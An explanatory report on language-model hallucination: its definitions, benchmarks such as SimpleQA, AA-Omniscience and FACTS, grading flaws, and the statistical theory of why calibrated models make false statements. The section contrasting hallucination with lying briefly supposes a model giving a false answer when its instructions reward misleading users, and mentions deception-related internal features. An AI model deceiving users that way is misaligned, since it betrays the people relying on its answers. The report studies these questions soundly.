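# Factual Errors and Hallucination When Language Models Are Used to Retrieve Information

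## What counts as a factual error by a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how the text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. People now use these chatbots like encyclopedias and search engines, to find a date, a name or a rule, or to learn what a long document contains. The answers are usually fluent whether or not they are right. Researchers call an answer a hallucination when it is plausible but false, or when the document the model was working from doesn't support it.

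Three chatbots were asked "What does PGGB stand for?" and each invented a different expansion. PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership organisation for people who work in film and high-end television production. It can also stand for the PanGenome Graph Builder, software for comparing many genomes at once, which Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) presented in *Building pangenome graphs*. An invented expansion looks just like a real one, so a user who had tried only one of the chatbots could not have told from the reply alone that it was false. Having two correct answers also complicates grading, because a grader whose answer sheet listed only the guild would mark the genome software wrong.

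### How a language model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually one of the more probable, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable token, which is one reason the same question can get different answers at different times.

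The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are typically billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. During pretraining, the developer runs text through the model, has it predict each next token, and after a wrong prediction shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have done better. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a blog essay that describes these steps, puts the amount of text at trillions of tokens. The finished weights contain no readable list of facts. The model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state about the world from its weights alone, and training instilled this knowledge because it helped the model predict text.

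Prediction often yields truth. After the words "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word is also the one that makes the sentence true, as Routledge (2025) points out in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*. The essay from Astral Codex Ten has a contrasting case, a sentence that breaks off at "I went out with my friend Mr." A surname has to follow, but nothing in the text settles which, and "Smith" is about the best anyone can do. An obscure abbreviation is closer to the second case than it looks. The initials and the usual form of organisations' names narrow the choice, and a fluent phrase will fit them even if the weights hold nothing about the guild. Nothing in next-token prediction compares the finished sentence with the world. (Why mostly true training text still leads to false statements has a statistical explanation, which comes later.)

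After pretraining, a model continues texts but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then adjust its weights further in post-training, using sample conversations and scores for whole answers. During this stage, the model learns to answer questions and to decline some. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to a paper by the company's researchers, acknowledges that post-training should ideally remove the errors left by next-word prediction but does not fully do so.

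### Recall and supplied documents

A language model can answer a factual question from its weights alone, which is called closed-book recall. It can also use text in its input, such as a contract that a lawyer pastes in or web pages that a search tool fetches. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software automatically finds documents that seem relevant and places them in the input before the question.

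Documents supplied to a language model become part of the text it continues, and they make some continuations far more probable, such as a name printed on the page. But the model still predicts every token using its weights, so an answer can mix what the documents contain with what the model learned in training. The user may not be able to tell the two apart.

### Factuality and faithfulness

A statement is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with the source given to the model, whether or not that source is right. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same distinction to classify hallucinations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also divides factual errors into contradictions, where a statement conflicts with real-world facts, and fabrications, where the model invents something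 that does not exist. Naming the wrong winner of a real prize is a contradiction, while the made-up expansions of PGGB were fabrications.

A statement can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two firms signed a contract on 3 March 2021, but a clerk typed "3 March 2012" in the copy that a user gives to a chatbot. The user asks when the firms signed.

| Answer | Agrees with the copy | Agrees with the world |
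|---|---|---|
| The firms signed on 3 March 2012. | yes | no |
| The firms signed on 3 March 2021. | no | yes |
| The firms signed on 12 March 2021. | no | no |
| The copy gives the date as 3 March 2012. | yes | yes |

The answer "2012" is faithful to the copy but false, while "2021" is true but unsupported by it. The training data may have included a press report of the deal, or the model may have produced the right year by luck, and the user cannot tell which from the copy. Answering that the copy gives the year as 2012 would be both faithful and true, but it would not help someone who needs to know when the contract runs out.

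"Hallucination" originally referred only to output that was unfaithful to a source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers in machine translation first used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even if the passage was true. The word spread later, as models became more capable, to statements that conflict with facts about the world. Researchers from these fields can still disagree about whether a particular answer is a hallucination. In one of the paper's examples, a model has a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while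 a researcher who tests general knowledge might not.

Their remedy is to make every test declare its assumptions. A test needs a reference world *W*, which settles what counts as true; a view of that world, meaning the part of it that the model can see; and a conflict policy *P*, which settles which source wins when two disagree. For an input *x*, a function *T* then labels each separate claim *c* in the answer as true, false or unknown. The answer hallucinates if

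*T*<sub>*W,P*</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c*.

When a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, with no documents attached, the reference world is the official record and the model's view of it is empty. An answer naming Haruki Murakami is a hallucination, since the winner was Jon Fosse, even if the answer adds a true remark about Murakami's novels. For a summary of a company's earnings report, the reference world is only the report, and under the policy, outside knowledge cannot override it. In the contract example, the disagreement between "2012" and "2021" is entirely about *P*.

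The formula is narrower than ordinary usage in one respect. It labels a claim "unknown" if nobody can check it against the reference world, and Liu and colleagues do not automatically count such a claim as a hallucination. Summarisation researchers would count it if the source did not support it. Their wider usage suits people who look things up in documents, because an unsupported sentence in a summary misleads readers about what the document contains, even if the sentence is true. Because the definitions differ, two published hallucination rates may measure different things, and a claim that a technique cuts hallucinations by 40% has little meaning unless its makers say which definition they used.

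### Abstention and calibration

A model can also abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". An abstention makes no true or false claim about the subject, and it would have been a good reply to the PGGB question from any model that lacked the fact. OpenAI argues that no model will ever answer every question correctly, since some are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

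A model can abstain usefully only if there is some signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. That signal may be the probability the model assigns to its answer, or a confidence percentage it includes in its response. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the answers are right.

If a well-calibrated model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 30% confidence, it will get about 45 of the first group and 15 of the second right. That makes 60 right answers and 40 false ones. If it instead abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, it gives about 45 right answers and 5 false ones, and leaves 50 questions unanswered. The user loses 15 right answers and avoids 35 false ones. Whether that is better depends on the use, and a doctor checking a dose will probably judge it differently from someone playing a quiz.

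If the model were poorly calibrated and only 30 of the 50 high-confidence answers were right, the same rule would let through 20 false statements. Even perfect calibration may not help identify errors. A model that assigns 60% confidence to its answer on each of the 100 questions and gets 60 right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. And if a calibrated model answers every question in the same assured tone, its user still gets 40 false statements with no hint of which ones they are.

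Researchers have often failed to distinguish false answers from admissions of doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 of the papers' first authors surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues would exclude both abstentions and hedged answers ("I'm not sure, but maybe") from hallucination, reasoning that a hedge at least prompts the reader to check. Excluding abstentions seems right. Whether to exclude hedged answers again depends on calibration, because a hedge that accompanies every answer, right or wrong, gives the reader no information.

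### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit?

A person who hallucinates seems to perceive something that is not there. Applied to software, the word can suggest a mind that has briefly lost touch with reality. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the borrowed psychological terms that encourage unfounded assumptions about what goes on inside these systems. In 2024, Hicks, Humphries and Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that a language model cannot misperceive because it perceives nothing, and that its false answers come from the same process as its true ones. They also thought the word suggests the wrong fix, because it implies that better inputs would prevent the errors.

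Some critics prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for when a patient with brain damage fills a gap in memory with a false account, without meaning to deceive. The metaphor attributes errors to missing knowledge, which fits the PGGB answers well but fits the contract example poorly, since a model may misreport a document it has been given. Kim and colleagues consider the term too narrow even for closed-book errors, because a model sometimes gives the right answer once the user rephrases the question. The Glasgow philosophers objected instead that "confabulation" implies something unusual happens when an answer is false.

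Their own proposal was "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They distinguished a "hard" form, in which the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his aims, from a "soft" form that requires only the indifference. They argued that a chatbot meets the soft definition whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design directs them at producing convincing, human-like text, and truth is a by-product. They were more cautious about the hard form, which depends on contestable assumptions about machine intentions.

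Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, denies that chatbots are indifferent to truth. He argues that next-word prediction can track truth indirectly, just as a compass helps a walker find geographic north although it responds only to a magnetic field. He adds that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, which a chatbot lacks, and that nobody calls an actor's rehearsal bullshit, even though the actor is indifferent to whether his lines are true. His longer scholarly reply, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025), argues that the label also makes it harder to teach students to use the tools critically. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports another reply, in which Gunkel and Coghlan observed that "bullshit" is as anthropomorphic as the words it was meant to replace, and defended "hallucinate" and "confabulate" as better metaphors.

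The compass comparison is persuasive up to a point. Models answer well-documented questions correctly too often for this to be an accident, and developers now score answers for correctness in post-training, which weakens the claim that the systems are built only to sound convincing. But an indirect guide is reliable only where the thing it follows correlates with the truth. The training text is a good guide to Shakespeare's plays, but it may contain almost nothing about a rare abbreviation, and the model will still produce a phrase for it. The two sides largely agree about the mechanism.

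"Bullshit" also cannot serve as a name for the errors, because it describes how a model produces all its output, including true answers. This report uses "hallucination" instead, in the sense given at the start and without implying that a model perceives anything. The word covers both false recall and misreported documents, and it appears in most of the research and in the names of the tests. Kim and colleagues also keep it as their general term, while dividing it into narrower categories.

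Hallucinating is different from lying. On the traditional philosophical account, a liar makes a statement he believes to be false, intending the listener to believe it. A hallucination requires neither the belief nor the intention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a student who guesses at a hard exam question instead of admitting uncertainty. The essay from Astral Codex Ten uses the same comparison to argue that "shameless guesses" is a better name. Its author had first wanted to call them lies because of research that, by his account, found features related to deception in a model's internal activity during a hallucination. Friends talked him out of it, because the model has no better answer that it is holding back. Even if the internal signal is real, it would show at most that something in the model registers the answer as doubtful,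 not that the model has the true answer and is concealing it. A model would come much closer to lying if it reliably gave the guild's full name when a user asked plainly, but a false one when its instructions rewarded misleading the user.

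## How is factual reliability measured, and how do current models score?

Researchers measure factual reliability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or documents given to many models under the same conditions. A grader marks the replies, and a formula turns the marks into a score. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of difficult questions that models must answer from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in December 2026 with 79% correct answers. It answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out easy questions, so neither figure shows how often the model is right or wrong in everyday use.

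### Short questions with one answer

Short questions are the easiest to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). An annotator wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change over time, and linked to a web page supporting that answer. The annotator then read replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the team dropped it if the two answers disagreed.

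The tested model answers from its weights alone. A second model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong name counts as incorrect even if the reply describes it as a guess.

Wei and colleagues combined the grades into an F-score. This is the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers as a share of all questions, and correct answers as a share of the questions attempted. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *c* right, the F-score simplifies to

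*F* = 2*c* / (*N* + *A*).

GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong and declined 1.0%, for an F-score of 38.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and declined 35.0%, for an F-score of 35.0. GPT-4o ranked higher, although it gave far more wrong answers. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right would reverse the order, with Claude at −7.2 and GPT-4o at −22.6. The F-score also rewards guessing, since a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, or about 19% for GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues acknowledged a loophole of this kind and suggested subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead.

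They also used the questions to test calibration. When they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. In a second experiment, they asked a model each question 100 times and recorded how often it gave its most frequent answer. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, that frequency roughly matched the chance that the answer was correct, which made it a better guide to accuracy than the model's stated confidence.

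SimpleQA quickly became an industry standard, but it had faults. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that it contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, as well as wrong reference answers and ambiguous questions. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and checked conflicting sources, leaving 1,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro led their first results with an F-score of 55.6. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that can search the web score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so it is useful only for testing what models recall without searching.

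### Scores that subtract wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, adopted the penalty. Software using GPT-5 drew questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy. The tested model gets no documents or tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

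One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Writing *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and abstaining replies, the three measures are

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

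hallucination rate = *i* / (*i* + *p* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. Partial answers and abstentions have the same effect on all three measures.

Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 in October 2026, cutting the question set from 6,000 to 3,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, along with 600 that it had published. It also corrected faulty questions and added new ones.

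Claude Fable 5.2 scored best at the maximum effort setting, which lets a model reason more before it answers. Its accuracy was 79% and its net score was 67. The difference is the percentage of wrong answers, about 12%, which leaves about 9% for partial answers and abstentions. The hallucination rate was therefore about 12 / (12 + 9), or 57%. Artificial Analysis publishes the scores as whole numbers, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

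Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest hallucination rates, about 4% each. At that rate, a model gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of all the questions. But both must have answered fewer questions correctly than Fable. Fable had the three highest net scores, at different effort settings, and the lowest of them was 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate scores 64 or lower only if its accuracy is about 66% or lower.

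LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the next lowest rate, 8%. In the 2025 results, Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tended to have higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates. A model with very low accuracy can still have a low hallucination rate if it usually declines to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong.

### Choosing a model for a task

Suppose a cautious model answers 50% of the questions correctly and 2% wrongly, and abstains on the other 48%. Its hallucination rate is 2 / (2 + 48), or 4%, and its net score is 48. The table compares it with Fable and a second invented model that has less factual knowledge than either and often guesses.

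| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Cautious model (invented) | 50% | 2% | 48% | 4% | 48 |
| Frequent guesser (invented) | 40% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 10 |

On 1,000 such questions, Fable would give about 290 more right answers and 100 more wrong answers than the cautious model. If one wrong answer does as much harm as *k* right answers do good, Fable's net score per 100 questions is 79 − 12*k* and the cautious model's is 50 − 2*k*. The two scores are equal when *k* is 2.9.

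Fable is the better choice for someone who wants ideas for a first draft and will check each fact before using it, because a wrong answer does little harm. When someone looks up a court deadline and nobody will verify the answer, the penalty *k* is far above 2.9 and the cautious model is better. With *k* at 9, one of the penalties that Wei and colleagues considered, Fable's value falls to −29, while the cautious model's is 32.

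The cautious model is even more attractive if software can pass its unanswered questions to a search tool. Jackson and colleagues recommend models with low hallucination rates for such systems, even if their accuracy is modest. But a model needs some knowledge to search well. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol, a software standard. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

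The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to any of these choices. The frequent guesser has a lower rate than Fable but gives two and a half times as many false answers. Fable's rate is higher because it covers only the 21% of questions Fable did not get right, and Fable guessed on more than half of those.

The launch results of November 2025 were much worse. Only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. Its accuracy was 36%, so it must have answered about 31% of the questions wrongly. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% implies that it answered about 49% of the questions wrongly and had a net score near −10.

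Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Still, most models score lower on version 1.1 than they did on the original, so easier questions can't explain the rise in the top score from 4.8 to 67. The leading model's hallucination rate rose over the year from 48% to about 57%, while its share of wrong answers fell from about 31% to 12%.

### Long answers, checked claim by claim

A biography or medical explanation may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single grade for the whole answer is not very informative. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023, instead splits the text into "atomic" claims. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and the number of prizes. A grader looks up each claim in a reference source (Wikipedia in the original work),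 and the score is the percentage of claims that the source supports.

SAFE, a method that researchers led by Google DeepMind published in 2024, checks answers using web search instead of a fixed source. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each to make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name. It discards claims that are irrelevant to the question, searches the web for evidence about the rest, and decides whether the results support each one.

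A plain percentage of supported claims favours short answers. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 90%, while an answer with only three claims, all supported, scores 100%. The SAFE researchers added a measure of coverage to correct for this. They chose a number *K* of supported facts that a reader might want, measured the share of *K* that the answer provided, and took the harmonic mean of that share and the percentage supported. If *K* is 20, the longer answer still scores 90% but the shorter one falls to 26%. The choice of *K* is a judgement about how many facts readers need, and a different *K* can change the ranking.

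Both methods can mark a true claim as unsupported because the grader looked in the wrong place, and mistakes in splitting the text affect the later steps. They are still necessary because good recall of single facts may not carry over to long answers, a question Wei and colleagues left open when they published SimpleQA.

### Faithfulness to a supplied text

FACTS Grounding compares answers with a supplied document, whereas all of the tests above compare them with facts about the world. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, such as to summarize it, and an instruction to use only the document. Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test with 1,719 examples, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version with the same examples and new judges.

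Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then judge the response separately. A response fails if even one claim that needs support from the document lacks it. The judges also fail a response that avoids the request, such as one that explains a fall in revenue by saying only that the company "faced challenges". Without this rule, a model could score highly by writing almost nothing. The final score averages the percentages from the two judges.

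Google's suite also includes a closed-book test and a test with a search tool. The December 2025 results show that a model can do well on one test and poorly on another.

| Model | Faithful to document | Closed-book recall | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

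Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored about five points lower on the document test. Claude 4.5 Opus did poorly from memory and well with search, so its closed-book score was a poor guide to how it would perform with a search tool. The table's search scores cover only a tool that Google supplied; audits of the search products people actually use come later. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the document test with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

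Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a narrower test. A model summarises a supplied document, and a classifier that Vectara trained for this purpose labels the summary as consistent or inconsistent with the document. Vectara's "hallucination rate" is the share of summaries labelled inconsistent.

That figure shares little more than a name with the AA-Omniscience rate. Vectara divides by the total number of summaries, while Artificial Analysis divides by the number of questions a model did not get right. Fable's 12 wrong answers per 100 questions could be reported as 12% of all questions, 13% of the questions it answered either rightly or wrongly, or 57% of the questions it did not get right. The rate for summaries also depends on what is counted. If a model writes 100 summaries with 20 claims each, and ten summaries contain one unsupported claim each, the rate is 10% of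 summaries but 0.5% of claims. A model's rank on one of these measures is not evidence of its rank on another.

### Grader errors and faulty answer keys

Graders are fairly reliable when they only have to compare a short reply with a reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. In a larger check, they had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. On inspection, 15 of the 56 were acceptable, which is 1.5% of all the answers but more than a quarter of the apparent errors.

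Numerical answers are particularly hard to grade. When asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, one model answered 8,333, and the original grader marked this wrong because the reference answer was 8,282. Haas and colleagues gave each numerical answer an acceptable range, which made the reply correct. Such changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 without any change to the model. A range avoids penalizing rounded answers, but it also gives credit for precise figures that are slightly wrong.

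The grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published for AA-Omniscience in 2025 were inconsistent about numbers that differed slightly from the reference answer. They counted "100.2 million" as correct when the reference was 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference was 28 million. Moving one percentage point of Fable's answers from wrong to partially correct would raise its net score from 67 to 68 and lower its hallucination rate from about 57% to 52%.

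Judging a long response against a document is much harder. Cheng and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The counts below are calculated from the figures they report.

| Judge | Unfaithful responses caught (of 68) | Faithful responses wrongly failed (of 252) | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% |

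A judge that passed every response would have agreed with the humans 79% of the time, more often than either model, without detecting any unfaithful responses. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful responses. If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, a model whose responses were all faithful would score only about 78%, and a real gap of ten points between two models would appear as less than four. This calculation is rough because the rates probably vary from model to model, but small differences on FACTS Grounding deserve little weight. The judges may also favour their own output. Using one judge from Google and one from OpenAI reduces that bias, but neither judge comes from the other companies whose models are tested.

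Even a perfect grader will mark a true answer wrong if the reference answer is false. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA questions had a real fault. For one question, reputable sources disagreed about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. For another, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had appeared at an exhibition in two years, but the answer key listed only one.

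Faulty answer keys matter most for the best models. If 3% of the AA-Omniscience answers were false and Fable had given the true answer each time, its real results would be 82% correct and 9% wrong, for a net score of 73 rather than 67. A quarter of its apparent errors would be mistakes in the answer key.

### Leaked and hand-picked questions

If a benchmark's questions and answers are in a model's training text, the model can reproduce them, and its score rises without any gain in general knowledge. On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, where it publishes its own runs of the test, the research organisation Epoch AI flags one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, as a suspected case. The usual defence is to keep questions private. Artificial Analysis does this for some of its questions and also compares scores on the public and private sets. Across 86 models in October 2026, the average difference was 0.2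 points. This is limited evidence against contamination, because the public questions for version 1.1 were new at the time and few models could have trained on them. The comparison will be more informative for models trained after that date.

Selecting hard questions lowers every score and can also distort the ranking of models. For the closed-book part of FACTS, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five freely downloadable models all got wrong. Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, which cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 58.4 to 55.6.

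The team also favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had got wrong. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original SimpleQA, and two newer Claude models lost about four points, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. This selection explains part of the drop, at least for GPT-4o. The newer Claude models may share gaps with the older one, though Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such loss.

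### Instructions and effort settings

The wording of the instructions can change how often a model abstains. Until August 2026, Epoch AI gave models the SimpleQA Verified questions with no advice about guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so the results reflected willingness to answer as well as knowledge. Epoch AI then told models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the retested models, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI withdrew the old scores.

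The new scores better measure what models know, but they no longer show whether a model would have admitted ignorance. AA-Omniscience gives the opposite instruction, so a model can be highly accurate on one test and much less accurate on the other, even if the questions are equally hard.

Fable performed about the same at its three highest effort settings. Its accuracy was 77%, 78% and 79%, and its net score was 64, 65 and 67, which implies 12% or 13% wrong answers at each setting. Effort may matter more for Gemini 4 Carbon, whose 4% hallucination rate is for medium effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports a rate of 11% at high effort. Artificial Analysis revised its question set that month, so effort may not account for the whole difference.

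## Why does training on true text still produce false statements?

Training text contains mistakes, and language models repeat some of them. But a model trained only on true statements would still make false ones. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text well, and a good predictor has to give some probability to plausible statements that its training text neither confirms nor rules out, although most of these are false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a first version of this claim. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) extended it to models that answer questions and can decline to answer.

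### Form before content

For their preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author. They told it to reply with a day and month, and only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

All three replies were proper dates because the training text contains far more examples of the form of the answer than of its content. A model can learn that a date follows "was born on" from any sentence about someone's birthday, but it can learn Kalai's birthday only from sentences that state it, and the training text may contain none.

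In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and city. The models first learned how common each detail was among all the people described. Their performance then plateaued at the level a model could reach without knowing about any individual. They learned which details belonged to which person only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. As soon as the models learned about individuals, they also began to give confident wrong details for people who were not in the training text, though with less confidence than for people who were. An earlier survey, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), reports a similar order for models trained on ordinary text, which learned facts more slowly than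 grammar and recalled common facts better than rare ones.

A model that has learned only the form can still predict text well. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" on a phone keyboard is predicting well, but if it writes such a sentence from scratch, the sentence will almost certainly be false. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, the best prediction is a probability of about 1/365 for each date. A model that picks a date using those probabilities will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

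### Turning a model into a classifier

Proving that every well-trained model makes such errors is harder, because some models make none. A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only recites sentences from an error-free training text. Both predict new text poorly, so the proof has to connect errors with good prediction. Kalai and colleagues make this connection by comparing the task of producing valid text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid.

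The analysis starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. The training text contains no errors and comes from a source that gives each text *x* a probability *p*(*x*). The trained model gives each text a probability *p̂*(*x*), the product of the model's probabilities for the successive tokens.

The judging task is a test in which half the texts come from the training source and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. For each text, one calculates *p̂*(*x*) and labels the text valid if the result is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Otherwise one labels it an error. Writing *err*<sub>iiv</sub> for the share of wrong labels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and *err* for the probability that the model generates an error, Theorem 1 states that

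*err* ≥ 2 × *err*<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*.

The model's error rate is at least twice its misclassification rate, minus two corrections. The first is the ratio of valid texts to errors. This ratio is small for birthdays, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, but it is large for yes-or-no questions, where the theorem gives only a weak lower bound on the error rate.

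The second correction, *δ*, measures calibration. Let *T* be the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold. *δ* is the difference between the share of the training source that falls in *T* and the share of the model's own output that falls in *T*. A model can have a *δ* of zero and still have learned very little, for example if it gives every plausible text the same probability.

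The proof has one case for each kind of wrong label. An error that scores above the threshold makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. Valid texts that score below the threshold make up twice as large a share of the training source as of the test. If *δ* is small, texts below the threshold must make up nearly the same share of the model's output as they do of the training source. Valid texts below the threshold can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

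Suppose the source mentions 1,000 people's birthdays equally often, and the model has learned 800 of them. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364,000 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The 800 known birthdays each have probability 1/1,000, so the classifier labels them valid. Every date for the other 200 people has probability 1/365,000, so the classifier labels all of these dates invalid, including the correct ones. It mislabels 200 of the 1,000 valid statements and none of the errors. Valid statements are half of the test, so *err*<sub>iiv</sub> is 10%. With *δ* at zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%, and the model's actual rate is 19.9%.

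If the model instead recited only the 800 birthdays it had learned, it would make no errors. All of its output would fall in *T*, compared with 80% of the source, so *δ* would be 20% and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

### Why pretraining leads to calibration

The argument therefore depends on *δ* being small after pretraining. Training minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the training text. Suppose 90% of a model's output falls in *T* but only 80% of the training source does. Scaling down the probability of everything in *T* by a common factor, and scaling up the rest to compensate, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss changes under this scaling at a rate of exactly *δ*. If the model can represent such a simple adjustment, training should keep making it until *δ* is close to zero.

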